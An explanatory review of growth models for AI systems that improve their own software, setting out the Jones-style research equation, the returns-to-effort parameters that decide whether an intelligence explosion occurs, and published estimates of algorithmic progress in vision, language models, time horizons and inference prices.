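# Parameters of growth models for AI systems that improve their own software

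## What do the growth parameters mean, and why do small differences matter?

Growth models of AI self-improvement are short systems of equations that relate the pace of AI software progress to the amount of research going into it, when AI systems do some or all of that research. Economists and AI forecasters use them to work out whether progress would speed up, hold steady or slow down after AI systems take over from human AI researchers. The models share a feedback loop in which better software lets an AI company do more research with the same chips, and the extra research produces better software. A few exponents determine whether this loop strengthens or weakens with each cycle.

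The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in a 1965 essay imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument tacitly depends on the design step repeating, with each machine building a more capable successor. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the explosion need not follow if improvements get harder to find or another input to research runs short, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains.

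Most papers weigh the loop against rising difficulty using a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In Jones's model, researchers produce ideas, and each idea makes the next one harder to find, so technology can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. The recent work on AI keeps Jones's equation but replaces the growing human population with a population of AI systems that do research, which grows because of the research itself.

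A software intelligence explosion, a term that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduced in 2025, is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from software alone, while hardware and human labour stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines it more precisely, requiring the proportional growth rate of the software level to keep rising however high that level gets. The definition is restricted to software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips have to wait for manufacturing and construction (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

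Researchers define "intelligence explosion" in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances happening in months or less, which requires self-sustaining acceleration, though that may not be enough. "Recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. According to a note by two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, some people apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI research, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of such definitions.

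### The growth equation

Jones's equation, applied to AI software, is

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the software level: how good AI algorithms, data and code are, usually measured by how little computing a fixed result needs. If the same result needs half as much computing as before, A has doubled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is effective research labour, the work of people and AI systems together, counted in equivalent human researchers. The constant c sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to think about:

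growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

The difficulty exponent β determines how much harder further growth becomes as the software level A rises. Each time A doubles, the growth rate from a given research effort is multiplied by 2^(−β). A team of constant size therefore achieves half the percentage growth after each doubling if β is 1, and about a fifth less if β is 0.3. β should be positive because researchers can find each improvement only once and tend to find the easy ones early. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

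The parallel-labour exponent λ describes how the pace changes when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers, E, multiplies the pace by 2^λ, so the pace doubles if λ is 1 but increases by a factor of only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. Duplicated work and coordination problems push λ below 1.

The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort. When research effort E and software A have both been growing at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production*. This is because the growth rate of A stays constant only if the boost from extra labour exactly cancels the drag from rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. If research labour doubles every year and r is 1.4, software doubles 1.4 times a year.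 Cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort, so r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This interpretation requires steady growth. If a team never grows, doubling its cumulative effort yields 1/β doublings of A in the long run, whatever the value of λ.

### Closing the loop

So far E could be anything. The feedback comes from a second equation, for the case where AI systems supply the research labour:

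E = k · A^θ

The constant k converts a software level into a number of equivalent researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems had expert-level research ability and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer would have the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The capability return θ is the percentage rise in effective research labour that follows a 1% rise in the software level.

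Putting the expression for E into the growth equation takes two steps. E^λ becomes k^λ · A^(λθ), and multiplying this by A^(−β) gives

growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λθ−β)

The constants c and k set the initial pace, and the sign of λθ − β determines what happens afterwards. A 1% improvement in software speeds up research by λθ percent through the extra labour, and slows it by β percent because the remaining improvements are harder. Growth accelerates if λθ is larger than β, or equivalently if θ·r > 1, where r = λ/β.

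Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition in a more general framework. They split θ into the effect of better software on AI capabilities and the effect of better capabilities on research effort, and multiply both by the return to research. They also allow each of these quantities to vary, so the condition can hold for a while and then lapse.

The three possible regimes are easiest to see in successive doubling times. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λθ) times as long as the one before it. Suppose the first takes 12 months:

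| λθ − β | θ·r | Successive doubling times of A, in months | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | below 1 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | growth fades |
| 0 | exactly 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | steady exponential growth |
| +0.5 | above 1 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | growth accelerates |

Even when growth fades, with λθ − β at −0.5, the software level rises 32-fold over the five doublings. This takes a little over eleven years, compared with five years for steady growth. In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality, since some limit would end the acceleration first. He also shows that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation. If A grew at a speed proportional to A·log(A), growth would accelerate forever, but A would still be finite at every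 date.

### Why only ratios can be measured

A has no natural unit, so the shape of its growth depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord notes, for example, that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength that tracks the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

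Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the scale on which exponentially growing research effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. This rule helps to choose between a quantity and its logarithm, but not between A and A², because if A grows exponentially then so does A². Suppose one analyst measures software by A and another by B = A². For the same history, the second analyst finds the same λ, but β and θ are half as large, so r is twice as large, say 2.8 instead of 1.4. The product θ·r is the same for both analysts, and they reach the same conclusion about whether progress accelerates.

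This is why Tadepalli works only with combinations of the parameters. Data on growth rates can determine λθ/β, which equals θ·r, but not β or θ separately, because changing the scale of A changes both. We therefore can't infer anything about acceleration from a published value of r without knowing which measure of software it uses and the value of θ for that measure.

Most authors set θ to 1. How safe this assumption is depends on what A measures. If A stands for inference efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to run a system of fixed ability, then doubling A lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips, and θ = 1 follows almost automatically. Ord makes this assumption explicitly and remarks that the result is a model of an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, since the AI systems in it become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. Whitfill and Wu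 (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add human researchers to the AI copies, so total labour is proportional to A only once the copies far outnumber the people.

If A stands for training efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a system of fixed ability, the argument is weaker. Better training software yields more capable systems rather than more of them, so modelers have to decide how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption matters because the existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. At r = 1.39, growth would fade instead of accelerating if θ were below about 0.72.

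Notation varies between papers, which makes the parameters easy to confuse. Whitfill and Wu write φ for 1−β, so their condition φ + λ > 1 is the familiar λ > β with θ set to 1. Readers who meet φ elsewhere should check whether it stands for 1−β or β, since confusing the two reverses the meaning of a high value. Erdil and colleagues use θ for the constant c. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ/β does but is a different quantity.

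### How fast is a tenfold speed-up?

Chan and colleagues work out what the equations imply if AI systems do all AI research. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, and set θ to 1. These values give r = 1.39 and λθ − β = 0.39.

Each doubling of the software level doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. It also makes further improvements harder, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−1.01), or just under a half. The net effect is a 31% higher growth rate, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one. The software level has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to reach ten times its initial value, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine doublings. They start from 4.5 months, an estimate of the current doubling time for training efficiency. The nine doublings then take roughly 4.5,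 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, or 17 months in total. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation starts from today's pace of progress. Replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions would presumably raise that pace immediately, before the feedback loop completed a single cycle, but the calculation omits this jump. It also assumes that the exponents stay constant.

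Shrinking both exponents to λ = 0.40 and β = 0.29 leaves r almost the same. Chan and colleagues do not consider this case, but their formula covers it. Each doubling of the software level now multiplies the pace by 1.32 through extra labour and by 0.82 through added difficulty, a net gain of only 8%. A tenfold speed-up takes about 30 doublings and 55 months. The table also includes an intermediate case with λ = 1.

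| λ | β | r | Rise in growth rate per doubling of A | Doublings until growth is tenfold | Total rise in A | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 31% | 8.5 | 370-fold | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 21% | 12 | 3,700-fold | 23 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.38 | 8% | 30 | 1.2-billion-fold | 55 |

When θ is 1, r determines whether progress accelerates, and λθ − β determines how fast. Since λθ − β equals β(θr − 1), if β is small, acceleration can be slow even when θr is well above 1.

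The intermediate case matters because λ = 1.40 is a strange value. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel more than doubles their progress, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Tadepalli, Ord, and Whitfill and Wu all restrict λ to at most 1. Under that restriction, with r still at 1.39 and θ at 1, the fastest possible route to a tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. This change is modest, so the 17-month figure does not seem to depend heavily on λ being above 1. It depends much more on λ not being far below 1.

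The total rise in A matters as much as the time it takes. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI software would have to become more than a billion times as efficient as it is today if λ = 0.40, but only a few hundred times as efficient if λ = 1.40. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is, but a billionfold gain is far more likely to run into a limit than a gain of a few hundredfold.

Small differences in r have similar effects near the threshold. If β and θ are fixed at 1 and the doubling time again starts at 4.5 months, the tenfold speed-up arrives after 17 months at r = 1.4, 31 months at r = 1.2, five years at r = 1.1 and about ten years at r = 1.05. At r = 0.9 it never arrives, and the growth rate has fallen by half after about five years and ten doublings. An error of 0.1 or 0.2 in r, which would be small in most of economics, can therefore be the difference between a rapid acceleration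 and one so slow that other things would probably intervene.

Researchers can estimate r from historical data more reliably than they can estimate λ and β separately. If research labour had doubled every year for a decade, software would have settled into about 1.4 doublings a year with either λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 or λ = 0.40 and β = 0.29. Such steady growth fits both pairs equally well, although the first implies a tenfold speed-up in 17 months and the second in 55. To tell them apart, researchers need data from periods when research effort grew unevenly, or direct evidence on what happens when more people work on a problem at once.

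## How fast has machine learning software improved?

Any estimate of r starts from a measured growth rate of the software level A. To measure this rate, researchers choose a fixed level of performance, such as a certain accuracy at classifying photographs, and track how much computing each year's best methods need to reach it. Almost every published rate of AI software progress comes from some version of this method.

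Some studies report halving times and others report yearly multiples. Both can be converted to log points per year, a growth rate in natural logarithms. A requirement that halves every T months improves by 8.3/T log points a year, and an m-fold yearly gain is ln(m) log points. For example, doubling every year is 0.69 log points a year and tripling is 1.10.

### Photographs and text

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI applied the simplest form of the method. Their fixed result was the error rate that AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, achieved on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They re-implemented 15 open-source models and recorded how much computing it took to match AlexNet. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months (0.52 log points a year).

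For the same collection of photographs, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. An old method can reach a low threshold with modest extra computing, so a new method saves little. A high threshold may be out of the old method's reach with any realistic amount of computing, which makes the saving look enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that moving the threshold could change the OpenAI rate by a factor of about ten.

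One approach avoids picking an accuracy threshold by fitting an equation to the published results of many models, in which accuracy depends on computing, the amount of data and the year. The rate of software progress is then roughly the improvement from one year at constant computing, divided by the improvement from one log point of extra computing. This approach also uses each model at the size its inventors chose, because a method designed for large amounts of computing may do badly with small amounts.

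Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended this approach to text. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicts the next word in two standard text collections. The computing needed for a fixed quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell by 0.99 log points a year (0.58 to 1.85). These intervals reflect only the uncertainty within their preferred equation. When they pooled the ten best of about 90 equations, the median halving time was similar, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

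The intervals are wide partly because methods improved at the same time as budgets grew, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Extrapolating the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large anywhere in their data. Their estimate stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text.

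### Broader measures of ability

Newer studies hold constant something closer to general ability. Individual benchmarks can't track progress over long periods because models reach the top score within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much extra training computing raises capability when the software stays the same, it uses Meta's Llama models, which come in families that share a training recipe and differ in size. Across three families, each one-unit increase in the natural log of training computing raised capability by 0.168 units on average. Frontier models gained 0.297 units a year beyond what their increased training computing explains. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77 log units a year, so the software improvement was equivalent to increasing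 training computing about 6-fold each year.

Because of the division, a small error in the 0.168 has a large effect on the rate. Each family also contains only four models. The Llama 2 family implies 4-fold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20-fold. The full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. The researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the rate would be 4- to 5-fold, or 1.4 to 1.6 log points.

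Some evidence suggests that the older averages understate the recent pace. In the same capability data, the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, these rates reflect hardware and software together, and the test that detected the acceleration also detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

Catch-up progress, the fall in the computing needed to match an ability that a frontier model already has, is faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, has put it at a factor of 16 to 60 a year, or 2.8 to 4.1 log points. We can't assume the frontier itself would advance at this speed, because developers who are catching up can train on the leader's outputs and copy its published methods, while the leader has nobody to copy.

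### Software's share of longer time horizons

An AI system's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It grows because developers use more computing power and because software improves. Modeling self-improvement on fixed chips requires an estimate of the software contribution alone.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same kind of division to separate software progress from growth in training computing. Within two families of models, 1% more training computing lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, which is 1.2 log points a year. Without better software, that growth would have required about 2.6 log points a year of extra training computing. Actual growth in computing accounts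 for about half of this. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to software and estimate it at 1.27 log points a year, or 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61.

Tadepalli takes a software share of 0.46 from this study, with a range of 0.31 to 0.71. These numbers follow if training compute grew by about 1.5 log points a year. Dividing 1.27 by the sum of 1.27 and 1.5 gives 0.46, and the same calculation with the two ends of the software interval gives the range.

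In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, software progress depends on computing for experiments. If that computing stopped growing because the supply of chips did, software progress would fade too, and growth in the time horizon would eventually fall to zero rather than continue at 46% of its current pace. They assume this partly for simplicity, and they note that the assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The 0.46 therefore describes a share of past growth, during years when everything was expanding at once.

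The share of progress that comes from better algorithms also depends on the task being measured. Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithms were roughly as important as computing power for progress on ImageNet. For text prediction, Ho and colleagues credited algorithms with only 5% to 40% of the improvement.

### The cost of running a system

All the rates so far concern training, though the time-horizon estimate also counts improvements made after pre-training. For inference efficiency, the best available evidence comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from April 2024 to November 2025. It focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their price close to the cost of the chips. The price of a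 given score fell 4.6-fold a year. After adjusting for hardware costs, which fell by about 30% a year, the annual gain from software was 3.22-fold, or 1.17 log points (90% interval 1.54- to 6.75-fold). A set of competition mathematics problems gave almost the same figure, 3.28-fold.

This estimate rests on 35 price observations over 19 months and is sensitive to which models are included. The researchers left out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score. When all open-weight models are included, the software gain on GPQA Diamond disappears, with a yearly factor of 0.85 and an interval of 0.43 to 1.70. Leaving out beaten models is reasonable, since a buyer would ignore them and many developers were aiming at something other than a cheap GPQA score. But it means the 3.22 estimate describes the best models for one purpose, rather than models in general.

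As with ImageNet, the measured rate depends on the threshold chosen. Among all models, open and closed, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, before correcting for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with a measurement of energy efficiency, which rose 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. If that gain covers the whole two years, the annual gain is about 1.8-fold, or 0.57 log points, half their own rate.

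### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates above treat software progress as the same multiplier for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain in language modelling from its component improvements.

The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more computing the model needed to predict equally well. Most replacements increased the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from older LSTM networks to Transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the changes in one model gave a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding published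 estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that activate only some of their parts for each word brought the total to about 76-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They found most of the rest by varying the size of the models. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the Transformers gained more from each increase in computing. To reach a modest quality of prediction, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer. To reach a higher quality it needed 29 times as much, and at the training budgets of 2017 about 77 times. Early and modern Transformers improved with size at nearly the same rate, so the refinements since 2017 seem to give about the same saving at every scale.

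The saving grows with the training budget because the new design's error falls faster as computing increases. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training computing and q is larger than p. Setting the two errors equal shows that the new design's saving is proportional to C^(1−p/q). Gundlach and colleagues report that the measured gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year when training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, which implies an exponent of about 0.35. Each tenfold increase in the budget then raises the saving 2.2-fold, even with no new inventions.

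Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the account looks like this:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Does it depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | yes |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | no |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300-fold. Tadepalli, apparently citing an earlier version of the study, gives a larger total of 6,930-fold, of which 2,700-fold depends on scale. In both versions, dividing the total by the scale-dependent part leaves about 2.6-fold. Over 2012 to 2023, that is 0.09 log points a year, so software would double only about every eight years.

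In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stays fixed. Part of the software progress that the historical studies measured came from using the same invention with more and more training compute, and that part would stop. A company that held its training compute at the 2023 level would keep its 352-fold advantage over LSTMs, but the advantage would no longer grow.

Even so, 0.09 is too low as a general estimate of progress on fixed hardware. An invention whose benefit depends on scale still helps a company with a constant budget, by an amount that depends on the size of that budget. A company with a constant 2017 budget would have gained about 77-fold when Transformers replaced LSTMs, or 0.4 log points a year spread over 2012 to 2023. With a constant 2023 budget, it would have gained the full 3,360-fold, or 0.74 log points a year. The 0.09 estimate therefore applies to a period with no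 inventions like the Transformer, while 0.74 applies to a period with as many as there were from 2012 to 2023. Those years had one very large invention and one smaller one, which is too few to estimate how often AI researchers on fixed chips would find more. The researchers might also overlook such inventions, since one that helps only at large scale can look unpromising in a small trial.

The exact figures are uncertain. The extrapolation runs from very small models to training runs of about 10^22 arithmetic operations. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by up to 25% in either direction, most of the gain still depended on scale. Their total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the older estimate of 22,000-fold. Some of the shortfall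 may come from data and small innovations that they did not count, and some from an error in the older estimate. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true gain could be about ten times smaller than 22,000-fold after correcting for the tendency of methods and budgets to improve together. Spread over nine years, a tenfold correction would lower the yearly rate by about a quarter of a log point.

### What the measurements leave out

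Since 2023, much of the progress has come from post-training, the stages after pre-training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The text-prediction estimate and the retraining experiments both omit it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computing. However, these models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they cost much more to run. For a company that wants to run as many AI researchers as possible, this added cost offsets part of the large gain in training efficiency.

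Benchmark results show the same tension. Among the models that Gundlach and colleagues selected for price and performance, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. The price of reaching any fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. AI companies would presumably want the best models for their research.

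Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes training look more efficient than it was, because the small model's training compute excludes the compute used for the large model. The *Rosetta Stone* study dropped distilled models for this reason. The price study keeps them, which is right for measuring inference efficiency because distilled models are cheap to run. However, that saving is available only after someone has trained the large model.

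Gains from better data are hard to separate from gains from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two, so their figure of 0.99 includes both. The retraining experiments did not test data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the researchers who made the comparison claim a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Any work that people or AI systems must do to produce good data should count as research effort in the growth equation.

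Counts of arithmetic operations also miss gains from programs that do the same calculations in less time, such as FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step of the Transformer. These programs let a fixed stock of chips do more work each day. Prices should reflect these gains, at least in part.

AI companies could fill many of these gaps, but they publish little. In a video for investors made before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic describes its progress in terms of "compute multipliers" (Willison 2026, a transcript made with speech-recognition software). A 4-fold multiplier means that 25 units of computing can train a model that used to take 100. This is the fixed-performance method, and Anthropic multiplies the result by its physical computing to get "total effective compute". It also tells investors that the multipliers stack and that Claude, its AI model, will eventually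 discover them by itself.

The passage gives no rate of discovery, so it doesn't provide another estimate. Its claim about stacking is at least open to question, because the improvements in the retraining experiments together produced a 7.9-fold gain instead of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their individual gains. But those experiments used very small models, and Anthropic may know of improvements that combine better.

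### Which rate fits the growth equation?

The table converts the main estimates into log points per year. Intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise.

| Source | Result held constant | Data and period | Log points per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's error rate on ImageNet | re-implemented models, 2012–2019 | 0.52 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | accuracy on ImageNet | published image classifiers, from 2012 | 0.92 | 0.33–2.08 |
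| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | quality of text prediction | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 0.58–1.85 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | score across 38 benchmarks | 179 models, up to 2025 | 1.77 | 0–3.9 (range across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | frontier models, 2019–2025 | 1.27 | 0.67–3.61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | score on GPQA Diamond | 35 prices of open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 0.43–1.91 (90%) |
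| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining, all gains | quality of text prediction | small models, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 0.74 | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining, scale-independent gains | quality of text prediction | small models, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | – |

If the feedback loop works by running more AI researchers on the same chips, A should stand for inference efficiency, and the price-based estimate of 1.17 is the closest match. Tadepalli treats it as his main estimate but, because the data behind it are thin, pools it with three training-side rates from the table of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The result is 0.92 log points a year, with an interval of 0.42 to 2.02. A plain average of the four would be 0.79, so his method gives the 0.09 estimate less than a quarter of the weight. That seems defensible, since that estimate excludes inventions like the Transformer.

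Pooling training and inference efficiency is harder to justify, because training rates are an unreliable stand-in for inference rates. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the cost of running a model rises with the square root of the computing used to train it, because developers split any increase equally (in logs) between a larger model and more data. If better software shrinks the model and the data in the same proportion, a fourfold cut in training computing only halves the cost of running the model. A training rate of 0.99 would then correspond to an inference rate of about 0.5. Developers can beat this rule by training small models for unusually long or by distilling large ones, which may be why prices have fallen faster than the rule implies.

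For a model in which A stands for training efficiency, the relevant growth estimates are 0.99 log points a year for the period up to 2023 and 1.3 to 1.8 in the newer studies. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling every 4.5 months, or 1.85 log points a year, which is slightly above the top of that range. Every later doubling time in their model scales with the first, so if software currently doubles every 8.4 months instead, their tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months rather than 17, with λ, β and θ unchanged.

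## What returns to research effort does past progress imply?

An estimate of r needs a second growth rate to set beside the speed of software progress, namely the growth of the research effort that produced it. When both have been steady, dividing the first by the second gives r. Write g_A for the growth rate of software and g_E for the growth rate of research effort. The growth equation then implies

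rate of change of ln(g_A) = λ·g_E − β·g_A

Steady growth makes the left-hand side zero, which gives r = g_A/g_E.

Each doubling of the software level takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with imaginary AI systems that write research papers. The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, and every doubling doubles the number of systems writing. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, r is 0.63 and each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, r is 1.71 and each doubling takes 25% less time than the last.

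### When the ratio misleads

The division works only if software growth was steady. If it wasn't, the equation above gives a correction:

r = g_A/g_E + s/(β·g_E)

Here s is the proportional rate at which software's growth rate was rising. The simple ratio is therefore too high when progress was slowing and too low when it was speeding up.

Computer chess shows how large the error can be. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain in playing strength from each round of improvements. They treated a gain of about 99 Elo points as equivalent to doubling the computing power. They measured research effort by the number of tests volunteers ran each day on proposed changes. Software efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the ratio is 2.4. But fitting the full growth equation to the same history gives an r of 0.83, with a standard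 error of 0.15.

The fitted exponents, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, explain the gap. With effort growing at 23% a year, they imply that Stockfish's 55% growth rate was falling by about 17% a year, and that the project could sustain a rate of only about 19%. The ratio method treats the 55% as permanent.

This problem is probably smaller for AI research than for chess. A gap between current growth and sustainable growth closes at a rate of roughly λ·g_E. For Stockfish, half the gap disappears in about eight years. If research effort grows by 0.85 log points a year, as it has at OpenAI, half the gap disappears in less than two years even with λ at 0.5. However, AI progress may have been speeding up since 2024, in which case the ratio understates r. If the growth rate of software has been rising by 10% a year, the correction adds about 0.1 to r with β at 1, and about 0.4 with β at 0.3.

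### What a full statistical fit can and can't determine

The growth equation has three unknowns, λ, β and c, and each pair of dates supplies one equation. Four measurements of the software level would be enough if progress were smooth, but it is uneven. Stockfish, for example, improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore treat progress as random, with an average that follows the growth equation, and allow for occasional large jumps. They then look for the exponents that make the observed history most likely. For Stockfish they had 255 measurements.

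Even plentiful data may not separate λ from β. The clearest case is the productivity of the whole US economy, for which *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) gives the best-known estimate. From 1948 to 2014, productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample for separating the exponents by 1 − ρ², so the 67 years of data are about as useful as three years of uncorrelated data.

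When Erdil and colleagues refitted the economy-wide data, they estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. Both estimates are too imprecise to be very informative. The estimate of their ratio, λ/β, was much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, because the errors in the two exponents mostly cancel.

The data support a narrow range for r only if we assume that λ is positive, meaning that research staff affect productivity. The economy-wide data do not establish this, since a test for any such effect gave a p-value of 0.13. It is easy to believe that researchers matter, but that doesn't show that this particular count of researchers is the right one.

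The chess data give better evidence because testing fluctuated more independently of progress. The same test gave a p-value of 0.004, though the model that included research effort predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than one that left it out. Progress may also affect the amount of testing, since volunteers might run more tests when the program is improving quickly.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of the other software fields in their study. They started from a very broad prior distribution, with a median r of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that one rate. To measure research effort, they counted how many people had written relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. The resulting medians are close to the simple ratio. For image recognition, the median is 1.44 and the ratio is 1.45. For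 reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, they are 1.58 and 1.66. It seems fair to read these results as ratio estimates with error bars. We can't check whether the growth equation fits a field with only one observation.

### The choice of denominator

SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, have the highest return of these fields, with an r of 3.54. Their r is high because the field grew slowly. The published ratios imply that the number of authors grew by about 0.08 log points a year for SAT solvers and 0.64 for image recognition. SAT solvers took two years to double in efficiency, while image classifiers took nine months, but dividing by a small growth rate can make a modest rate of progress look like a very high return.

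Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the main estimates for language models, which Chan and colleagues use in their calculations. Ho and Whitfill first applied the single-observation method to counts of papers, which gave returns of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for image recognition. The estimate for reinforcement learning also falls in the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues report.

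Papers are an odd measure of the effort behind commercial language models, so Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the company's staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year, or 2.3-fold, and its spending on computing grew by about 1.3 log points a year, or 3.7-fold. If only people count as research effort, software growth of 0.99 log points a year gives r = 0.99/0.85 = 1.16.

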